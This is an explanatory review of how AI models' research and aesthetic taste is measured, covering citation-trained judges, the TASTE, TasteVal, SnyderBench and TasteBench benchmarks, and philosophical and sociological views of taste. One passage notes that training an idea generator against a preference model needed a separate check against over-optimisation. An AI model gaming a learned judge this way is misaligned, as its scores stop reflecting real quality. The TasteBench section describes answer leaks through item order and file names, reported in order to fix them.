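One comparison is of the sources that proposals and papers cite. If a proposal and a paper each cite ten works and share two, they cite 18 different works between them, so their similarity is 2/18, or 11%. Zhong and colleagues matched every proposal with the most similar paper and every paper with the most similar proposal, averaged the similarities in each direction, and combined the two averages. To compare ideas, they had a language model check whether a proposal and a paper agreed on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer kinds of agreement counted for more.

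The 2026 papers matched one another at only 16% to 21% on sources and 11% to 14% on ideas. The six models averaged about 26% of this human level on sources and 18% on ideas. By the weighted count, the models covered only about 2% of the papers' ideas, compared with about 12% for other researchers' papers.

People had an advantage because a paper from August could build on a discovery made in February, while the agents' library contained nothing after December. There were also more human papers than agent proposals, with up to 5,188 papers compared with 300 proposals per run. To test whether this difference in numbers mattered, Zhong and colleagues generated as many proposals as there were papers, but the agents' scores levelled off well below the human level.

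The agents matched the researchers more closely on what to study than on how to study it. In one case, both worked on language models divided into parts called experts, which are slow to load from storage. The researchers retrained the model to reuse the experts it had just loaded, while the agent proposed predicting which experts would be needed and loading them early. The agent's proposal counts as a mismatch on approach, although it sounds sensible.

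A match or mismatch with human ideas therefore doesn't prove that a model's taste is good or bad. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

Those reviewers were 11 people who read 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which was which. Half of the proposals had no counterpart among the human papers, and Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether these were missed opportunities. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers gave:

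| | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers they matched | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with no counterpart | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Papers with no counterpart | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is reasonable on average, though the difference in overall rating between matched and unmatched proposals is tiny. The reviewers also labelled the proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, so many of the ratings may reflect a low opinion of AI. And one or two of the 48 unmatched proposals could be excellent, whatever their average rating. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall rating of 75 and thought it came from a human paper.

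### What the record leaves out

All three studies rely mainly on work that somebody finished and made public. Tong and colleagues' conference test includes submissions that reviewers disliked, but none of the records covers projects that students dropped after a week or grant applications that failed. If a judge has to sort a thousand raw ideas, many of them will be worse than anything in its training data. It also can't learn from the records whether the abandoned ideas would have worked.

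Citations and journal decisions reflect fashion and prestige as well as merit. *Forsaking your own* (2025) cites the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1961 gave examples of scientists resisting new ideas because the ideas went against the science in vogue or because of the discoverer's standing. Tong and colleagues do not show their judge any author's name, but the people who cited the papers saw the names, so prestige can still affect which answers count as correct.

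To deal with this, Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. This is good evidence that the judge has learned more than whose work gets cited. It doesn't rule out fashion, because the same person can write both fashionable and unfashionable papers. In one example they print, the judge's reasoning includes a step on "citation momentum".

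Citations can be slow to reflect a paper's importance. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published the mathematics behind principal component analysis, now a standard way to summarise many measurements with a few. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, found that more than a century passed before citations of Pearson's paper rose sharply.

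Suppose someone had trained a citation judge in 1911, when Pearson's paper had 2 citations and another statistics paper from 1901, on a question that soon went out of fashion, had 40. (I invented these numbers.) The gap of 38 citations, or 95%, passes even Tong and colleagues' stricter filter, so the other paper counts as the right answer. The judge would get no reward for preferring Pearson's paper, and a generator trained to score well with the judge would learn to avoid ideas like his, even though his mathematics was as correct in 1911 as it is today.

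Pearson's paper should win under Tong and colleagues' own definition, which counts citations in all future years. The error comes from stopping the count early. Requiring a wide gap in citations doesn't help, because a neglected paper will often lose by a wide margin. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late and suggest modelling how citations grow. That might help if neglected papers show early signs of their later success, but Ke and colleagues noted that the citation models of 2015 could not predict delayed recognition at all.

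Cases as extreme as Pearson's are rare. To see how common delay is, Ke and colleagues examined 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, $t_m$, and added up how far the paper fell below it:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year $t$ and $c_t$ is the number of citations the paper actually received that year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, and a 1951 physics paper that few people cited until 1994 scores 1,722. Most papers score low, with no clear break between them and the sleepers. A judge trained on early citations will therefore rank most pairs of papers in the same order as their long-run citation counts, but it will underrate some of the ideas that a person with exceptional taste would be praised for spotting.

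Citations also depend on luck and on factors unrelated to a paper's argument. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, simulated scientists who cited largely at random produced both ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) describes a physics paper that received its first citation after ten years. In 2004 the physics paper became a well-known example of a neglected paper, and people studying neglect in fields such as marketing began to cite it for that reason.

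Journal decisions are available sooner than citation counts, but they have their own biases. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms. Journal standards also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 classified 46.7% of recent ones correctly, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on newer articles. The first model also labeled about 50% too many pitches as exceptional.

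The paper proposes using the models for triage, with people reviewing the cases where a model is unsure, which would save a lot of work. On the 10% of pitches where the models were most confident, they named the correct tier of journal 94.6% of the time on average. But this measures agreement with journals' decisions, so a model could be confident in rejecting an unfashionable idea because journals have always rejected ideas like it. An editor who wanted to catch the next Pearson would need to read some of the confident rejections too.

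### One researcher's taste

A judge trained on a whole community's choices gives everyone the same ranking. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tries to learn what particular researchers prefer. Its system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and learns how much weight a researcher gives each criterion. If proposal A scores one point higher than B on novelty and one point lower on generality, someone who cares twice as much about novelty will choose A, and someone who cares twice as much about generality will choose B. The system can add rules for preferences that fixed weights don't capture.

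Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for training and 10 for testing. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking can match both. Yet on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the personal model scored only 0.693, while the shared starting point scored 0.680 without any personal data. With 70 test comparisons, that difference amounts to about one answer. Using Tong and colleagues' judge as the starting point gave 0.644, so the choice of shared starting point mattered more than adapting to the person.

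Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated ideas, and the team trained a separate preference model on each person's ratings. They did the same for three language models acting as researchers. These are the shares of pairs that each preference model ordered correctly:

| Trained on | Tested on PhD 1 | Tested on PhD 2 |
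|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each person's own model did best, but the other person's model was only 2 to 5 points behind. The models trained on AI ratings did much worse, but they also received a literature review that the other two did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

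Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each person. In blind comparisons, the PhD researchers preferred their own generator's idea to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 cases. Even the combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be chance, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. The training also needed a separate quality check to protect against over-optimisation. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full version of its own generator to the version without this check in 69 of 76 cases.

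These results suggest that scientists' tastes are mostly shared and partly personal, though nine people are too few to measure how much they differ. The personal part may still matter a good deal. Two researchers can choose different projects because they have different skills, and a field benefits when its members don't all pursue the same ideas. If every laboratory used the same judge to pick its projects, many would work on the same few ideas, even if the judge predicted citations very well.

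## Research taste scored by experts and by results

Citations and journal decisions show what a field thought of finished work. To test whether a model can judge research before the results are in, researchers can ask experts which of two ideas they prefer, or let the model direct experiments and measure how far it gets. Four groups published such tests between August and November 2026, and the results seem to conflict. Models were worse than experts at choosing between research proposals but better at directing experiments. They designed better studies of American politics than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly asked less valuable questions. They also did badly at designing tests of AI and at scoring philosophical arguments.

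### Finding pairs that experts agree on

Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton built *TASTE*, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. (The graphic-design benchmark of the same name is unrelated.) A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. To get the questions, Baig and colleagues gave the model 93 proposals by people, had it work out what questions might have prompted them, and added some questions of their own. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks.

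Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each time, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Before the discussions, when two researchers each preferred one of a pair of proposals, they chose the same one only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. To see whether talking increased agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had been in the other conversation, so that one partner persuading the other couldn't by itself raise the figure.

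| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

So discussion raised agreement only among the judgements researchers felt sure of, perhaps because it showed them which of their opinions they had good reasons for. The rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, since each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons. But averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so if the improvement is real, it came from the discussion and not from combining two opinions.

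To see why the researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by their main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, in 6% both people found the text confusing, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Giving different weights to importance, novelty and ease of execution accounted for 21%. If this sorting is roughly right, more of the disagreement was about things that closer reading or an experiment could settle than about what makes research good.

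As a last step, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions. A few proposals then appeared in a large share of the pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with the official answer an estimated 77% of the time. That is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.54, up from 0.06 at the start.

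The estimate is a little uncertain because, for many of the pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, often from two different people. *TASTE* reports 83% agreement when only people who had scored both proposals are compared, but this covers just 50 of the pairs. The official answers also come from very few people, two of whom supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, so a model's score depends heavily on how well its choices match those two researchers' taste.

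### Nineteen models near chance

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the worst 41%, each with a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. If all 19 had guessed at random on every pair, we would expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%, almost exactly the range observed. The comparison is rough because Baig and colleagues averaged each model's results over several ways of asking, but the ranking is still very weak evidence that some models choose better than others.

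Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, as long as it could see the questions. It got only 31% right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

Models seem to have failed on those 18 pairs because they rewarded the proposal that answered the question more directly. They had been instructed not to, because all the proposals answered it well enough. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

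The models may also have been able to predict the researchers' preferences better than their choices suggest. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. But the models' own preferences had little to do with novelty and mostly followed their judgments of importance, which hardly matched the researchers' preferences.

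Baig and colleagues' method of producing the proposals probably made the test harder for models than for people. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a model acting as grader kept the best one in every group of four. After further selection, a model picked the best of ten polished versions of each remaining proposal. These steps removed most of the proposals that a model could recognize as weak, so the remaining differences in quality are largely ones that Opus 4.6 missed. Other models may well miss them too. A model that does poorly on these pairs could still be useful for sorting through a thousand raw ideas.

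People also had trouble picking proposals that would do well. In December 2025, the team had a model write 40 proposals. One member shortlisted three, and two colleagues picked the two they thought best. The team entered both in a real selection round without saying that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last.

### Taste measured in hours of computing

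Experts' opinions matter less if a tester can measure what a researcher achieves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two abilities, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It can read the task, study the data and search the internet, but it can't write or run experiment code. It describes an experiment to a second model, the coder, which runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then chooses the next experiment. The coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

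Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million for training a small language model. The text is full of spam, menus and cookie notices. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet all nine languages count equally towards the score. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter each language and how many times to repeat the Zulu text.

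For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. The experts had the same coder and the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

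The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours of computing the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{hours of computing the model needs to reach it}}$$

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the weaker of their two final scores. Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours, and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead takes 40 hours to reach a final score that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers from different tasks with a geometric mean, so a model that scores 4 on one task and 0.25 on another averages 1.

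Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain amount. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the results varied enormously between them. The comparison favored the experts in one way, because it set the average of the model's runs against the best human attempt. A model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

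From 2023 until December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months, a rate that would increase it 16-fold in a year. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored how quickly each run reached them, they found no acceleration. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, or improved about 1.8-fold a year.

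Both trends can be real, because later experiments in a run usually bring smaller gains. Suppose an expert's score is 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, and it finishes at 1.05. A model that is always 0.10 ahead reaches 1.00 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4, and it finishes at 1.10. The second model's multiplier is twice the first's, although its final score is less than 5% higher.

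If progress is faster at the start of a run than at the end, the multiplier will rise faster as models approach the experts' level, even when their final scores improve steadily. The multiplier matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, while the final scores show whether models are finding much better solutions.

### Taste or metric optimisation

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell has objected that TasteVal measures skill at optimising a metric, not taste. In every task, somebody else has already chosen the problem and the number to improve. In most research, deciding what to measure is a large part of the work.

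Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes and gives nearly the same answer each time. They also acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test the ability to choose problems, and that their results may overstate progress if that ability improves more slowly.

They tested how much the metric mattered by hiding it on four tasks, telling the model only that someone would score its work, not how. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the metric. In almost every run, the models built their own test of progress. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it thought the hidden test would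 contain, as a sensible person would.

The way models won also supports the objection. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. If scores vary by 0.02 from run to run, a gain of 0.01 may be due to chance, and a researcher who treats it as a real improvement has misread the result. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of taste includes interpreting results, so a model can be worse at part of what they want to measure and still get a competitive multiplier.

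They also looked for original ideas. A model sorted 540 solutions submitted by models according to how much they borrowed from published work, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, and 92% of them were standard recipes or combinations of known parts. The experts were also optimising a metric, which makes the comparison fair but suggests that the tasks give researchers little reason to invent anything.

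Still, optimising a metric efficiently takes judgement. A model that tries things at random wastes its hours on the chip and gets a low multiplier. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. A simple baseline is to guess that each score will be the same as the last one. The models closed about half the gap between that baseline's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. Someone who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and most scientists would call that ability a form of taste.

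The dispute over the definition matters because forecasters use numbers like these. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes, among other things, that models are improving as quickly at choosing problems as at experiments, and TasteVal can't show whether that assumption is true.

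### Good designs for lesser questions

Hall and Myers scored each proposal's question and design separately in SnyderBench. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. To show the models what good taste looks like, Hall and Myers gave them summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, who had been one of Hall's advisers.

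PhD candidates in American politics, along with AI graders, then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers. They didn't know which was which, and Hall and Myers chose candidates who weren't very familiar with his work. The graders said which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

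GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 onwards, graders preferred the designs of almost all the leading models to Snyder's. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is a weak design because those states usually differ in other ways too. The 2026 models used natural experiments, in which chance determines which cases fall into each group. Very close elections are one example, because places where a candidate barely won should be much like places where the same kind of candidate barely lost.

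That doesn't mean the models would design better studies than Snyder today. He published many of these papers decades ago, and methods for separating cause from effect have improved since. His designs also had to work with data that existed, whereas nobody has tried to carry out the models' proposals. A natural experiment can look excellent on paper but be impossible to carry out because the records are missing. Hall and Myers say they would like to test models against ideas that Snyder hasn't published yet, which would remove some of the models' advantage.

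The models' questions mostly lost to Snyder's on value. This comparison favoured Snyder because his papers in the test were highly cited. The models' ordinary attempts were compared with some of the best questions of his long career, and many of his own unused ideas might also have lost to those questions.

The human graders did not consistently agree about whose questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether the quality of a question in political science means anything definite, and whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second suggestion doesn't fit their experiment very well, because the graders didn't know who had asked each question and could have favoured people's questions only by guessing which ones they were.

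The models' losses can still be meaningful when agreement is low. Suppose every grader prefers Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, but each grader's choice of pairs is random. Two graders would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of the pairs. Chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa would be zero, even though every grader favours Snyder overall. The graders' votes would be good evidence that his questions are better on average, but they wouldn't show which of two particular questions is better, which is what a developer needs to know to train a model to ask better questions.

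### Judging evaluations and arguments

On 20 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR is best known for tests that rate a task by how long it takes a person. An update added longer and more open-ended work, including two tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes both. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to this summary, the researchers considered none of them useful, but reports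 differ on how close the best ones came to being useful.

An evaluation that needs another day of work and one that makes no sense both count as "not useful". Evaluations are also hard for people to design. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took an average of 30 hours to design and build, and they revised or threw out the ones that failed any of three reviews. Many first drafts by people would presumably not be useful either. Still, the result shows that METR's staff couldn't yet give this job to a model and use its output as is.

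In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no answer key, so the scores were presumably compared with experts' opinions of the arguments. If so, people came closer to those opinions than the models did, much as researchers did on TASTE.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Task | Reference standard | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
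| TASTE | Choose between two AI safety proposals | A confident researcher's preference | Other researchers, at 77% | Best model at 60% |
| TasteVal | Direct experiments on a set problem | Measured score on hidden data | Best expert attempt at each task | Best model 2.3 times as efficient |
| SnyderBench: design | Design a study of American politics | Blind graders' preferences | Snyder's highly cited papers | Most leading 2026 models ahead |
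| SnyderBench: question | Ask a question worth answering | Blind graders' preferences | Snyder's highly cited papers | Models mostly behind |
| METR: evaluations | Design a new test of AI | METR researchers' scores | What METR's staff would find useful | None useful, by one press account |
| METR: arguments | Score philosophical arguments | Presumably expert opinion | Human scorers | Models behind |

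AI improved a great deal between August and November, but better models in the later tests can't fully explain the difference in results. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, no better than guessing. The same model, which Jaffe and Sherburn call Opus 5.0, had a multiplier of 1.12 on four TasteVal tasks, about level with the best human attempts.

On TASTE, a model makes one choice and never finds out whether it was right, so it can't learn from its mistakes. On TasteVal, it soon sees a score and can drop a bad idea. A model that can't tell in advance which ideas are good may therefore still do well on TasteVal, though foresight helps because bad experiments use up the budget.

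Training probably widens the difference. Newsroom America notes that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is slow to confirm or hard to define, as in choosing a new research direction. We would therefore expect models to be strongest on tasks that return a score quickly, as Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks do.

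The human baselines also make the results seem to conflict more than they do. The experts' 77% on TASTE applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher had a strong and confident preference. On the unfiltered judgements, the experts barely agreed with one another, so a model could hardly have scored much lower than they did. Experts were better than models at judging clear cases, but TASTE doesn't show who is better at close ones.

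The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at designing studies than at choosing questions. Epoch AI's staff found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run, and in IdeaTaste, agents matched researchers more closely on what to study than on how to study it. SnyderBench's graders judged designs on paper, so a design that nobody could carry out may still win.

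In principle, someone could test the choices on TASTE by carrying out the proposed projects. The fellowship they were written for gives two people four months on each project, so completing all 50 in the benchmark would take about 33 person-years. Even then, the results would show which projects succeeded, but not which were worth doing. A successful project might answer an unimportant question, and a failed one might save other groups from trying the same thing.

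## Judging design, art and prose

Someone who doubts a research proposal can carry it out and see what happens, but no later measurement will settle whether a finished poem or poster is any good. A tester can therefore score one person's judgement of the work only against other people's judgements, and needs some reason to trust those people.

Most discussions of this problem still start from Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

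The key in the wine provides a check on the tasters' judgments that doesn't depend on anyone's palate. Without the key, the tasters would have done badly on the measures used earlier for models, because they disagreed about the fault and a majority vote would have gone against both. But the key proves only that the wine had leather and iron in it, not that these make wine worse.

Hume believed that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a property of the object. He still thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He reconciled the two views by arguing that certain qualities in objects naturally please people, but that many people fail to notice them or are in no state to enjoy them.

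Hume thought a good judge needs five qualities. The first is delicacy, the ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture. Practice sharpens it, and Hume wanted critics to go over an important work more than once because a first reading is hurried and confused. Comparing a work with others helps a critic judge how much praise it deserves. Freedom from prejudice includes seeing the work as its intended audience would, and good sense helps the critic judge whether its parts serve its purpose. Hume believed few people have all five qualities, and he defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of those who do.

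### Finding a good judge

The usual objection, as the philosopher Peter Kivy stated it, is that the definitions are circular. Good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works.

*Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) probably gives the best reply. People show good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art too, so we can recognise them without knowing which works are good. Practice and comparison require only a large and varied supply of works, including bad ones. For delicacy, the remaining trait, Hume relies on the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, without critics having to certify him first.

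People can draw rough rules from works that have lasted a long time and use them to test a critic. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, for example, a disciple stretches out his arms, and the hand farther from the viewer is too large. If a visitor points this out and keeps noticing similar errors in other pictures, while a companion misses them, that is evidence that the visitor has the better eye. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an oversized hand may not be a fault in a cubist painting.

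This reply avoids the circularity, but the test of time is slow and sometimes wrong. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and critics rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. Thomas Kinkade's paintings are popular even though critics dislike them. Windsor suggests that another two centuries may settle both cases. That is a fair philosophical answer, but it doesn't help a developer who needs an answer key within months.

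### Taste and social position

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had a less flattering explanation of why good judges agree. In *Distinction* (1979), he drew on 1960s surveys of more than 1,200 people to conclude that taste marks social position. University teachers and artists often chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* among their favourite pieces and manual workers hardly ever did, while the reverse was true of *The Blue Danube*. *Acquired tastes and the pleasures of imitation*, from the Stanford Humanities Center, explains that an acquired taste signals status because learning to enjoy difficult things takes time and money. It also warns that people who notice only this side of Bourdieu misread him.

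Bourdieu's evidence is about where tastes come from, and a taste can come from privilege and still be accurate. If a wine merchant's children can taste iron in a wine and a labourer's can't, the iron is still there. The evidence is a bigger problem for relying on critics' joint verdict, because ten critics who went to the same schools and read the same reviews don't give ten independent judgments. O’Brien and Ianni (2022) treat people in cultural jobs as a social group with tastes of its own, and expert panels for design and writing tests presumably come largely from that group.

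*Why We Like Things* (Celine Nguyen, 2026) describes an office that fits Bourdieu's account of taste. At the technology start-up where Nguyen worked as a designer, the chief executive encouraged staff to watch French New Wave films. Colleagues trusted the longest-serving designers, who dressed in Issey Miyake, for their taste as much as their work ethic. Nguyen writes that the industry now uses "taste" as a catch-all for the work that AI leaves to people. Those who use the word often don't explain it, but they treat taste like money, as something a person can have more of than a rival.

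Nguyen nevertheless finds Bourdieu's view "oppressively jaded". She orders cardamom pastries because a former girlfriend, who grew up speaking Swedish, used to bake them. The influence is social, but she is hardly seeking status. She prefers an idea that Hannah Arendt took from Kant. A person who calls something beautiful can't prove it, but is trying to win other people's agreement, and so has to imagine how the thing looks to them. Nguyen's evidence is anecdotal. Bourdieu's explanation fits her old office well, but her example is enough to show that it doesn't cover every preference.

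### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

If people pick up their preferences from one another, a famous work may owe some of its fame to luck. This is hard to check, because Homer became famous only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round the difficulty by running the same small history eight times. (Duncan Watts later worked on the survey of common sense.)

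They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and ran two experiments on it with 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

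In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to overlook.

To measure how much a song's success varied, the researchers calculated its share of all downloads in each world, $m_{i,j}$ for song $i$ in world $j$. They then averaged the difference over the 28 possible pairs of worlds:

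$$u_i = \frac{1}{28} \sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

If a song gets 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference is 4 percentage points. Chance would produce some difference even if nobody saw the counts, so the researchers split the people who had chosen alone into random halves, each about the size of one world, and compared the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed more than the halves did, and they differed most when the page ranked the songs by popularity. Downloads were also spread less evenly across songs in every world than among people choosing alone.

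Watts later gave an example in the New York Times. The song "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 among people choosing alone, but first in one world and 40th in another.

Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity among people choosing alone as their measure of its quality. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Popularity is therefore a fair way to tell very good songs from very bad ones, but it doesn't reliably rank the songs in between. The measure of quality is also crude. The median participant played only one song, so a song could score well partly because its title attracted clicks.

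The experiment also gives a reason to treat agreement as weaker evidence of quality. When listeners could see the counts, their choices within a world were more alike, but the winners differed more from world to world. Someone who saw only one world might take the agreement there as a sign that its listeners could recognize good songs.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the ranking so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. Popularity then matched appeal less closely, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. But the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

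That recovery gives Hume some support. School syllabuses and praise from earlier critics show each generation that others valued Homer, much as a download count would, so his survival is weaker evidence than Windsor's reply requires. It is still evidence if outstanding work tends to recover even when the count is against it. The experiments suggest a simpler precaution for anyone collecting preferences to train a model, which is to have people choose before they see what others chose.

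### A test that a program could pass without looking

A test based on good judges' private choices can still be bad if its builders present the items carelessly. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* describes TasteBench, a benchmark with 250 pairs of items. Eighty pairs are visual designs, and the others are brand identities, books and technical work such as diagrams and code samples. Three experts chose the better item in each pair, and all three agreed on 247. The benchmark's builders then found three serious flaws in it.

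The experts' choice came first in 95.6% of the pairs, including every non-visual pair, so a program that always picked the first item would score 95.6%. Test builders can fix this by randomizing the order within each pair and then checking that the better item comes first about half the time. When the team did this for 107 of the harder pairs, the share with the better item first dropped from 91.6% to 49.5%.

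File names also revealed answers. A program that looked only for telltale words in the names got 91.2% right. The team's remedy is to remove such words from file names and other identifiers, then run the program again. If it still scores well above 50%, some clue remains.

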